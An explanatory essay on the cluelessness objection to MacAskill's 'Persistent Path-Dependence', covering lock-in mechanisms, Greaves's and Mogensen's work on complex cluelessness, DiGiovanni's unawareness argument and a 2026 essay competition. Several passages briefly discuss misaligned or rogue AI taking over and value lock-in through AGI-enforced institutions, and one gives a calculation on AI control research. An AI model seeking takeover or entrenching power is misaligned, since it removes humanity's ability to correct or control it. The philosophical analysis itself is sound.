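# The cluelessness objection to MacAskill's "Persistent Path-Dependence"

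## What does "Persistent Path-Dependence" argue?

The cluelessness objection challenges the idea that people alive today can knowingly improve the very distant future. Its proponents can accept that some actions have effects lasting millions of years, but they deny that anyone can tell whether those effects will make things better or worse. The objection matters most for longtermism, the view that effects on the far future count most, or at least a great deal, in deciding what to do. It bears directly on *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill for the research group Forethought. He claims that within the lifetimes of people now living, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do nearly all the intellectual work that humans can do, could fix values and institutions for a very long time. If he is right, people today can do more for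 the long-run future than prevent it from ending early.

### Surviving and Flourishing

In *Better Futures*, the series that includes this essay, MacAskill (2025) separates two ways of making the future go better. "Surviving" is the probability that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century, for instance through extinction or permanent disempowerment. "Flourishing" is the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid such a loss, meaning the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a supplement to the series, approximates the expected value of the whole future as Surviving multiplied by Flourishing.

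Suppose that Surviving is 80% and Flourishing is 10% of the value of the best feasible future, which MacAskill describes as close to his own views. The product is 8%. Removing every risk to survival would raise it to 10%, a gain of two percentage points. Perfecting the futures in which humanity survives would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large. Raising Flourishing from 10% to just 12.5% would be worth as much as removing all the risk to survival. If Surviving were 99% and Flourishing 1%, perfecting the futures in which humanity survives would gain 9,801 times as much as removing the risk to survival.

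This arithmetic measures how much the future could be improved, but gives little evidence about whether anyone can improve it. MacAskill also thinks that the world neglects Flourishing, because people already have strong selfish reasons to avoid catastrophe and because a future can be wonderful by present standards while falling far short of what was possible. He is much less sure that work on Flourishing is tractable. He regards this doubt as the strongest argument against his own perspective, and because of it he places work on Flourishing in the same range of priority as work on Surviving instead of above it.

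The most common form of that doubt is that the effects of what people do "wash out" over long enough periods. In a footnote, MacAskill defines an action's effects as washing out by a given time if the action makes no predictable difference, or only a negligible one, to value at any later time. Critics usually make an exception for extinction, which nobody can undo, though MacAskill disputes this exception. Together, the two claims imply that longtermists should work on Surviving rather than Flourishing, however large the possible gains from Flourishing.

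### Path-dependence and lock-in

To answer the wash-out objection, MacAskill needs effects that satisfy three conditions at once:

- The effect is path-dependent. It could easily have failed to occur if history had gone another way.
- The effect is extremely persistent. In expectation it lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifespan, on the assumption that this lifespan is long.
- The effect predictably changes the expected value of the future. Someone who learns of it should revise their estimate of how good civilisation will be, even in the very distant future.

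MacAskill calls the combination "persistent path-dependence". Other writers often use the term "lock-in", which he finds awkward. If it means a state that society cannot leave, it omits rulers who could change course at any time but never do, which he considers a central case. If it means any state that will probably persist, what counts as lock-in depends on how finely the state is described. A coarse description counts a few thousand years of pleasant, open society as locked in, while a fine one excludes a civilisation trapped in an endless cycle of boom and bust.

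MacAskill prefers the definition of lock-in given by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman in "AGI and Lock-in". A feature of the world locks in at a particular time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer possibilities keep a non-trivial probability afterwards. Their most important case is global value lock-in, where the values that powerful actors might hold shrink to a small subset of the original range and no powerful actor is likely to adopt any others. Lock-in can happen without anything becoming fixed. If either the United States or China became the world's dominant power after superintelligence arrived, its system of government might later change a great deal, but the outcome of that contest could still narrow where civilisation ends up. Since "notable" uncertainty has no exact threshold, there is no sharp line between lock-in and ordinary path-dependence,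 and MacAskill treats persistent path-dependence as the basic idea.

### How values could outlast the people who hold them

One objection is that empires, religions and constitutions have come and gone, so there is little reason to expect the next ones to last. MacAskill compares history to a roulette ball, which moves wildly before settling in a slot. The comparison shows only that past change is compatible with later stability. His positive argument is based on the causes of that change. Rulers die, they cannot determine their successors' values, and they cannot build institutions that reliably carry out their wishes after they die. Inventions, disasters, rebellions and foreign rivals disrupt whatever plans remain. He assumes that AGI is reasonably likely within our lifetimes and that it will set off explosive technological growth, which could remove many of these causes within years or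 decades of one another.

MacAskill's most detailed mechanism is AGI-enforced institutions. Suppose a single dominant power, such as a country, company, alliance or world government, wants a constitution to hold indefinitely. It first trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have the goal of enforcing it. It then either lets the AGI govern directly or builds all military and police machines to obey the constitution, watch for attempts to build disloyal machines, and refer doubtful cases to the AGI. It stores copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine how the system behaves, in many places so that no single attack can destroy them all. Finally, it periodically reloads the original AGI to check that later versions, whose weights change as they learn, still have the original goal. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the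 US Constitution in place of the Supreme Court.

The scheme does not strictly require a world hegemon. One country could adopt it at home and keep a stable share of global power, or two countries could bind themselves by treaty if each could verify what the other's enforcement systems were built to do. The scheme depends on people being able to align an AGI reliably with a complicated text, and a treaty would also need large advances in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models.

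Immortality would remove another obstacle to persistence. Digital minds do not age and can move to new hardware, and AGI-driven medicine might halt ageing in biological people too. MacAskill asks readers to imagine that Stalin had uploaded his mind in the 1950s, or trained a close imitation of it, and then staffed the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Without outside interference, such a regime could continue indefinitely.

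Rulers who preferred to die could still pass on their values exactly, because most future beings will probably be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences. A dictator in such a world would not need secret police, because the population would sincerely approve of the regime. Values could also become entrenched without a dictator. If moral progress depends on new generations rethinking old questions, a well-meaning society that designs its successors to share its morality may stop that progress.

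People might also redesign themselves. MacAskill's examples are a religious zealot who chooses unshakeable certainty and a partisan who proves loyalty by making it irrevocable, and he expects social pressure to push more ordinary people in the same direction. Some preferences are self-reinforcing, such as a wish to obey a particular teacher and to keep wanting to obey. The long-term danger is that people who alter themselves in this way might also hold power for a very long time.

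The remaining mechanisms reduce disruption. At technological maturity, when society has discovered essentially everything it could, no new invention could upset the established order. Even before then, better forecasting would help leaders avoid many mistakes and natural disasters. Concentrated power removes competitors. A world dictator could give up power or think hard about ethics, but MacAskill considers this unlikely in someone who never has to face an opposing argument. He also expects dictators to be worse than the average person.

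Even a world with many powers could become static if defence were much easier than attack. Castles and trenches once favoured defenders, but only temporarily. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not, though he is not confident, that star systems also favour the defender, and in space the advantage might be permanent. An invader would have to move resources across light-years in full view. The defender could move its assets about at random, surround the system with dust that wrecks anything travelling near the speed of light, and threaten to destroy whatever the invader hoped to seize. Whoever received star systems in the first allocation could then keep them, whether they went to the first arrivals, to the highest bidders or by some agreed principle. That allocation could come early, because by his estimate minutes or hours of the sun's total output would be enough to send small spacecraft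 to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond it. He notes in a footnote that fixed borders do not amount to lock-in by themselves, because ideas can still spread across them.

### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime does not need all of this technology at the start. MacAskill imagines the leaders of a world government who can secure their position for only 10 years, but use that time to secure another 20, and then use those 20 to secure 40 more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", by analogy with the idea that people could live indefinitely once medicine adds to life expectancy faster than they age. The point of no return might therefore come well before the technology for permanent control exists. He thinks the American founders might already have passed it, if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds liberal principles into AGI-enforced institutions.

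A further footnote gives the mathematics. Let h(t) be the hazard rate, the risk per unit of time that a regime falls at time t given that it has lasted until then, and let H(t) be the total hazard accumulated by that time. The probability that the regime outlasts t is e^(−H(t)). This probability falls to zero if total hazard grows without limit, but if total hazard levels off at a finite amount H, the regime has a probability of e^(−H) of lasting for ever, which is about 37% when H equals 1. Total hazard levels off only if the hazard rate falls faster than 1/t in the long run.

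The 10, 20, 40-year example does not automatically satisfy this condition. If each term is twice as long as the one before and the leaders run a 10% risk of losing power in every term, they have a 35% chance of surviving ten terms (about 10,000 years), a 12% chance of surviving twenty (about ten million years), and no chance of surviving for ever. If the risk instead halves with each term, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, their chance of surviving for ever is about 81%. Any constant background risk, even one in a million each year, reduces that chance to zero, which is why the mechanisms that prevent disruption matter so much to the argument. But persistent path-dependence requires only persistence for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifespan, and a regime can achieve that even if it has no chance of lasting for ever.

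### How likely, and how much

MacAskill expects that rulers who could entrench themselves would try, because such attempts have been so common in history. His examples range from the crusade in which Pope Innocent III's forces killed about 200,000 Cathars to the purges of Hitler, Stalin and Pol Pot. An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly accelerates its own improvement, would give rulers more motive and more opportunity. A small lead could become a decisive one, new weapons and ideologies would give leaders a reason to tighten control at least for a while, and indefinite lifespans would make power more valuable to whoever held it.

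MacAskill's timelines date from August 2025, when forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus put the chance of AGI at 77% by 2045 and 90% by 2100. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a short summary of the essay, he put the chance of an intelligence explosion starting within ten years at over one in three. By late 2026, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* had a central estimate of April 2030, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a much later median expert date of 2050, but it uses a demanding definition of AGI and assumes that AGI arrives this century.

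MacAskill sums up the stakes in one number. He expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes spread, to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. He offers this as his own view and does not derive it from a model. Its meaning is clearer with a standard identity. If V is the value of the future and X is everything that happens by 2100, then

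Var(V) = E[Var(V | X)] + Var(E[V | X]).

The first term on the right is the variance expected to remain in 2100, which he estimates is two thirds of the total. The other third is the variance in the future's expected value that depends on how this century goes, which is a large share for one century. But variance squares each deviation from the average, so a change for the worse counts as much as an equally large change for the better.

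### Persistence and sign

How long an effect lasts is a separate question from its sign, which is whether it is good or bad on the whole. Suppose an action moves probability d from one lasting outcome, B, to another, A. The action changes the expected value of the future by d × (value of A − value of B). Longer persistence increases the difference in value, and so raises the stakes, but we can't infer from it which outcome is better or whether the action makes A more likely rather than less.

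Several of MacAskill's own examples leave open whether the long-term effect would be good or bad. He takes no position on whether a permanent balance of power would be good overall. He warns that even a principled division of the stars might follow the wrong principles. If the American founders did steer the long-term future, they steered it towards what they would have preferred, which may not be what is best. In the following essay, he proposes practical steps but expects many of them to prove misguided or even harmful on further investigation.

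MacAskill defines washing out in terms of predictable differences to later value. An action whose effects fade makes no such difference, but neither does one whose effects last forever and are, as far as anyone can tell, as likely to be bad as good. The mechanisms he describes answer the worry about fading by supporting path-dependence and extreme persistence. But a predictable change in expected value also requires judgements about which lasting outcomes are better and which present actions lead to them. The cluelessness objection casts doubt on these judgements.

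## What is cluelessness, and what did Greaves argue about it?

Cluelessness is ignorance about whether an act's consequences over all time are better or worse than those of the alternatives. In 2000, the philosopher James Lenman made it a well-known objection to consequentialism, the view that only consequences make acts right or wrong. Hilary Greaves argued in *Cluelessness* (2016) that the cases Lenman and others had discussed were harmless, but that cases of a different kind do pose a problem. The objection to MacAskill's essay uses her concepts, although she has defended longtermism herself.

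### Why most ignorance about the future is harmless

Greaves imagines helping an old lady across the road. This slightly changes the timing of both people's journeys home, which delays or speeds up other travellers by a few seconds. Some of those travellers will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child leads a different life and affects other conceptions, and so on down the generations. The difference in value between the two possible children's lives is very probably larger than the value of one safe crossing.

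G. E. Moore and J. J. C. Smart suggested that effects like these shrink over time, like ripples on a pond. Greaves replies that the number of changed identities is likely to grow with each generation. We also can't assume that the good and bad effects will cancel out. If each of n effects independently adds or subtracts one unit of value at random, the total's average distance from zero grows in proportion to √n, from about 80 units after 10,000 effects to about 800 after a million. Greaves therefore concedes that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that one act will turn out better than another.

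Her solution is to judge acts by their expected value instead. Suppose that acts A1 and A2 could lead to distant outcomes E1 and E2. Let p be the probability that A1 would lead to E1 and A2 to E2, and let q be the probability that they would do the reverse. The difference that these outcomes make to the expected value of A1 compared with A2 is

(p − q) × (value of E1 − value of E2).

Helping an old lady across the road might lead to the birth of a murderous dictator in the 22nd century. But for every way that could happen, there is an equally plausible way that leaving her at the kerb could have the same result. The two probabilities are therefore equal, so the possibility of a dictator doesn't change the expected value of helping her compared with leaving her, however terrible the dictator would be. Greaves calls this "simple cluelessness", and in such cases we can decide based on the foreseeable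 effects.

Lenman objects that this reasoning depends on a principle of indifference, which tells us to give possibilities equal probabilities when we have no more evidence for one than for another. The principle can contradict itself, because the probabilities depend on how we divide the possibilities. If someone is about to take a book of unknown colour from a shelf, the probability that it is red is 1/2 if we divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red", but 1/n if we divide them into n colours. Greaves accepts that an unrestricted principle fails, but thinks that some restricted version must be true, because doctors and scientists rely on similar reasoning when they interpret medical trials. She admits that nobody yet knows how to state the restriction.

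Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, considers exact equality too strict a test even for Greaves's own example, since helping the old lady makes a later friendship with her more likely. He asks only that we have no reason to expect either act's unforeseeable effects to be substantially better than the other's. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* rejects Greaves's distinction altogether and concludes that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

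### Complex cluelessness

Greaves thinks the serious problem arises when a choice between two acts meets three conditions:

- We have some reasons to think that the unforeseeable effects of the first act would systematically tend to be substantially better.
- We have some reasons to think the same of the second act.
- It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

She calls this "complex cluelessness". Her main example comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. The Against Malaria Foundation pays for insecticide-treated bednets, and charity evaluators have repeatedly ranked it among the most cost-effective charities. When Greaves wrote, the standard calculation counted only the deaths the nets prevented among children under five. A child who survives might gain 60 years of life, but their survival also affects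 how many people live later.

We don't know which way that effect goes. The child may grow up and have children, but parents also tend to have fewer children when they expect more of them to survive. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) reports that in many studies lower fertility offsets the fall in child mortality, while in others births fall by less than one for each death prevented. Even if we knew that the population would grow, we would still have to decide whether that was good. More people put more strain on the natural world, but they also produce more inventions. Greaves also raises Emily Clough's worry that when foreign donors pay for health services, citizens may put less pressure on their own governments to provide them.

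Any of these changes could slightly raise or lower the risk of human extinction. Mogensen cites an estimate by Nick Bostrom that cutting this risk by one millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. If value is the sum of everyone's wellbeing, as the estimate assumes, even a minute effect on extinction risk would outweigh the life that the bednet saved.

We can't remove this uncertainty by appealing to symmetry, because the claim that extra people damage ecosystems involves different mechanisms and evidence from the claim that they speed up innovation. Greaves also denies that inconclusive arguments on both sides require us to give each conclusion a probability of 50%. Even if they did, the effects would cancel only if the possible gain and loss were equally large.

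### Choosing a number, or refusing to

A simple example with invented figures shows what is at stake. Suppose that a donation directly adds 60 years of life, and that its long-run effects are worth either plus or minus 10,000 years. If p is now the probability that the long-run effects are good, the expected value of the donation is

60 + 10,000 × (2p − 1).

The expected value is positive only if p is above 49.7%. Someone who settles on 51% gets +260 years and should donate, while someone who settles on 49% gets −140 years and should not.

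Greaves considers a sceptic who sees nothing special in this and argues that rational people must have definite probabilities, so each of us should settle on one and act on it. Greaves allows that this may be correct, but she explores an alternative, "imprecise credences", which represents a person's beliefs by a set of probability assignments instead of a single one. If the evidence doesn't favour any number between 45% and 55% over the others, the set includes them all. The expected value of the donation then ranges from −940 to +1,060 years, and the set gives no overall ranking of donating against not donating.

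Being unranked is different from being equally good. If the options were equally good, another 60 years of direct benefit would make donating the better choice. Here it would only move the range to between −880 and +1,120, which still includes both losses and gains, so the options would remain unranked.

The most permissive rule Greaves discusses for someone in that position counts an act as acceptable unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every probability assignment in the set. Donating and not donating are then both acceptable, but the choice resembles that of Buridan's ass, the donkey that starved because it could not pick between two equally good options. The rule doesn't explain why real cases feel so much harder. A stricter rule forbids an act if even one assignment favours an alternative, so it forbids both donating and not donating. Greaves finds this rule no more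 illuminating, since a person who must do something forbidden either way might as well pick at random. She tentatively prefers a view on which there is no determinate answer about which acts are permissible. That would explain the discomfort, because the person wants to follow the moral facts and those facts are not settled.

Greaves is not sure that the discomfort should be taken so seriously. Choosing a job, having children and going to war all meet her three conditions, yet most people make everyday decisions of this kind without feeling paralysed. Either would-be donors worry too much, or her conditions don't identify what really worries them.

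Mogensen concedes less to the sceptic, whose position he calls the "Naïve Response" because it understates how little we know. He combines imprecise credences with the permissive rule, which he calls the "maximality rule". He compares the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets, with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which arranges special experiences for critically ill children at an average cost of about $7,500. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, put the cost of saving a young child's life with bednets at about $4,500. Mogensen concludes that someone who cares only about doing the most good need not prefer the bednets. He expects the same to hold for GiveWell's other top charities, and doubts that projects aimed at the far future would do better, because there is little evidence that they work.

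This conclusion holds only if the set of probabilities includes some that favour Make-A-Wish. Mogensen admits that he cannot prove this and appeals to intuition. The maximality rule also has the awkward consequence that it can allow someone to turn down a guaranteed profit. Suppose a person is offered two bets, one after the other. Bet A pays $15 if some claim is false and loses $10 if it is true, while bet B does the opposite. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5, but if the person's credences in the claim range from below 40% to above 60%, the rule allows them to turn down each bet in turn. Mogensen thinks the competing rules also have flaws. He is still inclined to believe the usual effective altruist rankings, but doesn't know of a decision theory that supports them without playing down our uncertainty.

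One can take the problem seriously and still use a single probability. On this account, the important question is how fragile that probability is, meaning how much further thought would probably change it. Centuries of study would leave us at 50% in the case of the old lady, so studying it is pointless, but a week's reading might change our view about whether population growth helps the far future. The right response to complex cluelessness would then be to do more research wherever it could improve the decision enough to justify the effort, and to act on our best guess when we have to choose.

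This approach avoids two problems with imprecise credences. If credences are imprecise, a single probability function in the set can block a comparison between two acts by ranking them differently from the rest. Evidence also has less power to settle a question. For example, someone who starts with every probability between 0 and 1 that a coin will land heads may still have that whole range after any number of tosses. Forecasting provides some support for the approach too, since people who give exact probabilities for elections and referendums tend to beat chance even when they know little about the countries involved. But those questions are resolved within months or years, and forecasters can learn from their mistakes. Nobody has ever checked a forecast of an act's effects over a million years, so success in forecasting elections is only weak evidence that our best guesses about the far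 future are better than chance.

### Greaves's turn to the long term

In a talk at the Effective Altruism Student Summit in October 2020, Greaves returned to bednets and said she was "thoroughly clueless about even the sign" of their distant effects. More detailed calculations had not solved the problem. GiveWell's analysis by then covered non-fatal illness, stillbirths and mosquitoes' resistance to insecticide, but left out almost all effects on population size in later generations.

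One could try to estimate those effects too, but Greaves distrusts the arbitrary guesses this would require. One donor might guess that a larger population is better and another that it is worse, and each would spend money undoing the other's work. Greaves understands why some people ignore whatever they cannot estimate, or give up on effective altruism, but she hopes neither response is right.

Greaves tentatively favours the "go longtermist" response. People choose bednets for their immediate benefits, and the much larger distant effects are incidental. If those effects matter most, we should look for acts whose distant effects are easier to judge. She suggests reducing the risk of extinction and improving political institutions that will last a long time.

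Koehler, Wiblin and Harris (2020) asked Greaves about cluelessness again in a podcast interview released the same month, *Hilary Greaves on Pascal’s mugging, strong longtermism*. Her examples included a world government that might last indefinitely and the values that people build into a very powerful AI, both of which MacAskill's essay later examined in detail. She also argued that cluelessness should make people less confident in short-term projects as well as long-term ones, and so is no special objection to longtermism. That is a fair reply to anyone who favours distributing bednets over long-term projects because of cluelessness, but it gives no reason to think that a particular attempt to shape a world government would do more good than harm. Greaves, who has also written a paper with MacAskill defending strong longtermism, has made no known public comment on *Persistent Path-Dependence*.

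Friederich argues that focusing on the long term does not avoid complex cluelessness and can make it worse. Research into cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight might reduce the damage from climate change, but it might also persuade governments to cut emissions less. If a safety-minded company races to lead AI development in the hope of influencing which values become locked in, it might cause dangerous systems to arrive before anyone knows how to align them. Researchers can check a bednet charity's past record for side effects, but they have no comparable record for attempts to influence lock-in.

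He is less convincing when he argues that bednets escape the problem. He cites GiveWell's checks for harmful side effects and the decades in which poverty and child mortality fell despite predictions of ecological collapse. This evidence makes a disaster caused by overpopulation seem less likely, but it can't show how a change in population will affect people thousands of generations from now.

This ignorance matters so much because the effects persist. If the long-run effects in the donation example soon faded and were worth only plus or minus 10 years instead of 10,000, adding them to the 60 years of direct benefit would give an expected value between 50 and 70 years whatever p was, and the donor could ignore the question. If the effects lasted long enough to be worth plus or minus ten million years, the donation would be worth making only if p were above 49.9997%. The choice would then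 depend almost entirely on whether the lasting effects were more likely to be good than bad.

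## Why might we be unable to tell whether a lasting change is good or bad?

Donors who buy bednets can't tell how they affect the distant future, which is unsurprising because they aren't trying to change it. Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues that people who try to influence lock-in can't tell either, even though they choose their actions with the distant future in mind. He argued this in a sequence of four posts on "unawareness" in 2025. The sequence predates MacAskill's essay, but in a part of the fourth post headed "Focus on Lock-in" he criticises the same reasoning in earlier work by Christian Tarsney, Holden Karnofsky, and Greaves and MacAskill.

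Someone who rolls a die knows all six possible outcomes, just not which one will come up. Someone who tries to shape the next million years has never thought of some of the possible outcomes and has only a coarse idea of the others. For example, "AI takes over" covers a huge range of futures, some much better than others. DiGiovanni calls both kinds of ignorance "unawareness."

DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, replaces a single expected value with a set of them. To evaluate an AI takeover, he imagines more specific versions of it, such as one where the AI turns everything it can reach into paperclips and one where it leaves humans 1% of that territory. One reasonable person might give these versions weights of 80% and 20%, and another might reverse the weights. If the versions were worth, say, 0 and 0.5, the first person would value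 a takeover at 0.1 and the second at 0.4. As in Mogensen's maximality rule, DiGiovanni counts one action as better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every set of weights that the evidence allows.

He concludes that no action passes this test against any alternative, so caring equally about everyone our actions affect, anywhere and at any time, gives us no reason to choose one action over another. In his 2026 summary of the argument, DiGiovanni adds that we still have other reasons to act, such as honesty and compassion. He also doesn't think unawareness undermines everyday aims. We understand traffic well enough to know that wandering into the road makes injury more likely, and no reasonable set of weights implies otherwise.

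### Coarse outcomes and side effects

Focusing on lock-in seems to make the problem manageable. A small number of end states, such as extinction, rule by AI or rule by a dictator, would last for a very long time. If events in the next few decades decide which one we get, we don't need to predict the centuries afterwards. We only need to know which end states are better and how to make them more likely. DiGiovanni thinks this is, in theory, one of the strongest responses to unawareness, but he doubts that we know either.

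We might be unable to tell, for example, whether it would be better for humans to settle space than for misaligned AI to do so. Humans might think harder about ethics before fixing their values, or they might be unusually stubborn. Some human motives are cruel in ways that an AI's might not be. If nobody from Earth settled space, aliens might do so instead, which could be better or worse. MacAskill's figure of about 10% for Flourishing easily allows for such differences. Some comparisons are still easy, though we rarely face them as real choices. A regime that tortures most of its subjects forever is worse than a free and happy society, however we fill in the details.

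Even a correct ranking would not be enough, because an action aimed at one lock-in event can affect others. DiGiovanni's example is helping the United States win the race to build advanced AI. An American victory might make liberal democratic values more likely to last, but trying to win might increase the risk that misaligned AI takes over, and then no human values would prevail.

He develops the point with a calculation about AI control, research on keeping AI systems in check even if they have harmful goals. In one version, this work makes lock-in by a rogue AI 2 percentage points less likely and lock-in by benevolent humans 1 point more likely, with the remaining point going to other outcomes. If the benevolent future is worth 2 units and the rogue one 0.7, the work adds 0.0058 units of expected value. If the benevolent future is worth only 0.2, the work subtracts 0.0122. In another version,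 the work makes a rogue AI 0.2 points less likely. The work then adds 0.0010 units if all of that probability goes to the benevolent future, but subtracts 0.0003 if four fifths of it goes to a mixed category that includes wars and other catastrophes.

DiGiovanni says he made these numbers up, because he thinks nothing justifies narrower ranges. They show that the sign could flip, but not that the unfavourable figures are worth taking seriously. Anyone who includes a case in which benevolent humans produce a worse future than a rogue AI needs an argument that this is plausible.

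Uncertainty about how much outcomes are worth can matter even when their ranking is clear. Suppose we know that rule by benevolent humans is better than rule by rogue AI, which is better than rule by malevolent humans. An action moves 10 percentage points of probability from rogue AI to benevolent humans and 1 point from rogue AI to malevolent humans. It does harm overall if the gap in value between rogue AI and malevolent humans is more than ten times the gap between benevolent humans and rogue AI.

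### An illustrative calculation

A simpler example, with invented figures, brings out the main disagreement. Suppose that helping the United States win the race makes a liberal lock-in 1 percentage point more likely, in place of an authoritarian one worth 0.2 less. This gains 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002. Suppose it also raises the risk of an AI takeover by r percentage points, each of which costs 0.001. The net effect is

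0.002 − 0.001 × r.

Helping is worthwhile if r is below 2 and harmful if it is above 2. If we can conclude from the evidence only that r is between 0.5 and 3, the net effect is between +0.0015 and −0.001, and we can't use DiGiovanni's test to decide whether to help. A guaranteed bonus of 0.0001 would not change this, because the range would still run from +0.0016 to −0.0009. But someone who takes the midpoint, 1.75 points, calculates a net effect of +0.00025 and decides to help.

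### Is a best guess arbitrary?

DiGiovanni objects that we have no more reason to choose 1.75 than 2.1, which would reverse the decision. In *Should you go with your best guess?*, DiGiovanni (2025) points out that taking the midpoint isn't neutral, because the result depends on which quantity we average. Suppose takeover risk rises with the square root of the extra investment that the race attracts. An increase of 0.5 to 3 points then corresponds to 1 to 36 units of investment. The midpoint is 18.5 units, which would raise the risk by about 2.15 points and make the net effect −0.00015. Two people could therefore agree on all the evidence and still make opposite choices because one averaged the risk and the other averaged the investment.

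Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, replies that we have to choose anyway. He argues that every decision is a kind of bet, and that anyone who declines to help the United States behaves as if r were above 2. DiGiovanni answers that a choice need not express a belief about total consequences. People who can't rank two actions by their consequences can decide on other moral grounds, such as a duty to address atrocities happening now. This answer is less useful to people who care only about consequences, since they have no other grounds. Soares's point doesn't help them much either, because even if they must act as if they had a best guess, that guess may contain no information.

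Gregory Lewis argues that best guesses contain information, citing the success of political forecasters, and that we should follow our hunches about the far future if they are even slightly better than chance. DiGiovanni doubts that the forecasters' success carries over to the far future, and adds that hunches can also be worse than chance. In one of Philip Tetlock's studies, undergraduates forecast less accurately than "dart-throwing chimps". We may also be more likely to notice considerations that interest us, or that make our favourite projects look good. DiGiovanni therefore treats a hunch as one more piece of evidence that we don't know how to weigh.

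West (2026) offers a different defence in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*. When a new argument changes our minds, we often already knew the relevant facts but hadn't put them together. On this view, an estimate is the current result of a calculation that a limited reasoner has not finished. This explains how a best guess could be more than an arbitrary number, but not why two equally careful people should arrive at the same one, or why the finished calculation would probably have the same sign as the estimate.

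Another common reply is that the possibilities we haven't thought of cancel out. We don't know which option they favour, so we should expect them to favour neither. DiGiovanni, who attributes this reply to MacAskill and Soares among others, argues against it using the example of campaigns for the welfare of digital minds. Suppose we assume that the unknowns are balanced, and then realise that such campaigns might help misaligned AIs take over by winning them human sympathy. This discovery is also evidence about what else we may have missed, so it should presumably make us more pessimistic about the remaining unknowns, but nobody can say by how much.

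A defender of the reply could say that a discovery that breaks the balance later doesn't prove there was no balance before. We can give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads until we learn that someone has weighted it. But we have already made such discoveries. Early efforts to warn people about advanced AI presumably looked beneficial until critics worried that the attention might make the danger worse. That example is open to dispute, since the people involved may never have been very confident. Still, if past discoveries give us reasons on both sides, we are in what Greaves calls complex cluelessness, where we can't appeal to symmetry.

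DiGiovanni argues that when nothing else separates two options, weak evidence may still not favor either, because the options are unranked rather than tied, as in the bednet example. In the AI race, the bonus is 0.0001, but it would have to exceed 0.001 to make helping better throughout the range. He makes the same point about an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. If someone has no idea whether a pause would reduce the risk of catastrophe, learning that the letter has 40,000 signatures instead of 34,000 should not convince them that a pause would.

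The charge of arbitrariness also applies to DiGiovanni's ranges. If the highest reasonable value of r were 1.9 instead of 3, helping the United States would be better throughout the range and would pass his test. If it were 2.1, the test would be inconclusive. He admits that the limits are vague and somewhat arbitrary, but thinks a range still misrepresents our beliefs less than a single number does. That is plausible when the limits are far from the point where the sign changes, but close to that point the choice of limits decides the result, just as a best guess would.

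DiGiovanni's argument may also prove too much. In *Cluelessness Critiques Week*, a 2026 discussion thread on the EA Forum, a website for effective altruists, one participant compared giving 10% of their income to people in extreme poverty with spending it on a holiday. They found it implausible that anyone could be clueless about which was better. Another replied that the gift might lead people to eat more factory-farmed meat, or slightly speed up the arrival of dangerous AI. When asked whether he had ever taken an action he could justify by its expected consequences for everyone, DiGiovanni said he thought not. Many readers will take this as a sign that one of his premises is false. He thinks such intuitions are poor evidence, because nobody can directly perceive an action's total consequences and because we can have other reasons for preferring the gift.

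### The 2026 essay competition

In June 2026, the EA Forum announced an essay competition on DiGiovanni's sequence. In April, the competition's organiser, Toby Tremlett, had introduced a week of discussion about better futures by writing that people can improve the future either by avoiding catastrophes or by improving the futures in which we survive. He now asked whether he had been wrong and both options were "bankrupt". The competition attracted 76 essays, and the Forum published a selection in August.

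Aldred and Tremlett (2026) announced in *Results* that Elliott Thornley had won first prize and that Magnus Vinding and a writer using the pseudonym Impartial Partially had shared second. The judges did not award a further prize of up to $50,000 for an exceptional solution or a decisive critique, and the entries did not significantly change their minds. Mogensen was one of the three judges, but another was DiGiovanni, and the third, Jesse Clifton, had contributed key points to the sequence. Their verdict is therefore only weak evidence that the argument withstood the criticism.

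Thornley (2026), in *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, imagines a choice between three options. One saves 100 lives if a certain claim is true, another saves 100 if it is false, and the last saves one life for certain. We know so little about the claim that its probability, p, could be anything from below 1% to above 99%. The maximality rule allows us to save the single life, because either bet might save less than one life in expectation. But we could also toss a coin to choose between the bets. The expected number of lives saved would then be

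½ × 100p + ½ × 100(1 − p) = 50,

whatever p is. Tossing the coin is better than saving one life under every probability assignment, so it passes DiGiovanni's own test. Thornley generalises the result. Under standard assumptions, if an action is not the best option under any assignment in the set, some random mixture of other actions beats it under all of them.

This is a good argument against the claim that no action is ever better than another, but it doesn't resolve the AI race example. Helping is best if r is below 2 and not helping is best if r is above 2, so the argument rules out neither. Thornley would allow either choice. He suggests picking the action that looks best on the probabilities we would name if forced to, which he says takes us "almost back to where we began". Clifton objects that an action can be best under one assignment of probabilities and terrible under others. Thornley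 also proposed a practical test for finding actions that are never best. A $5 donation to the Make-A-Wish Foundation was supposed to fail it, because no amount of reflection would make $5 look better than both $4.99 and $5.01. He later conceded in the comments that the test doesn't work.

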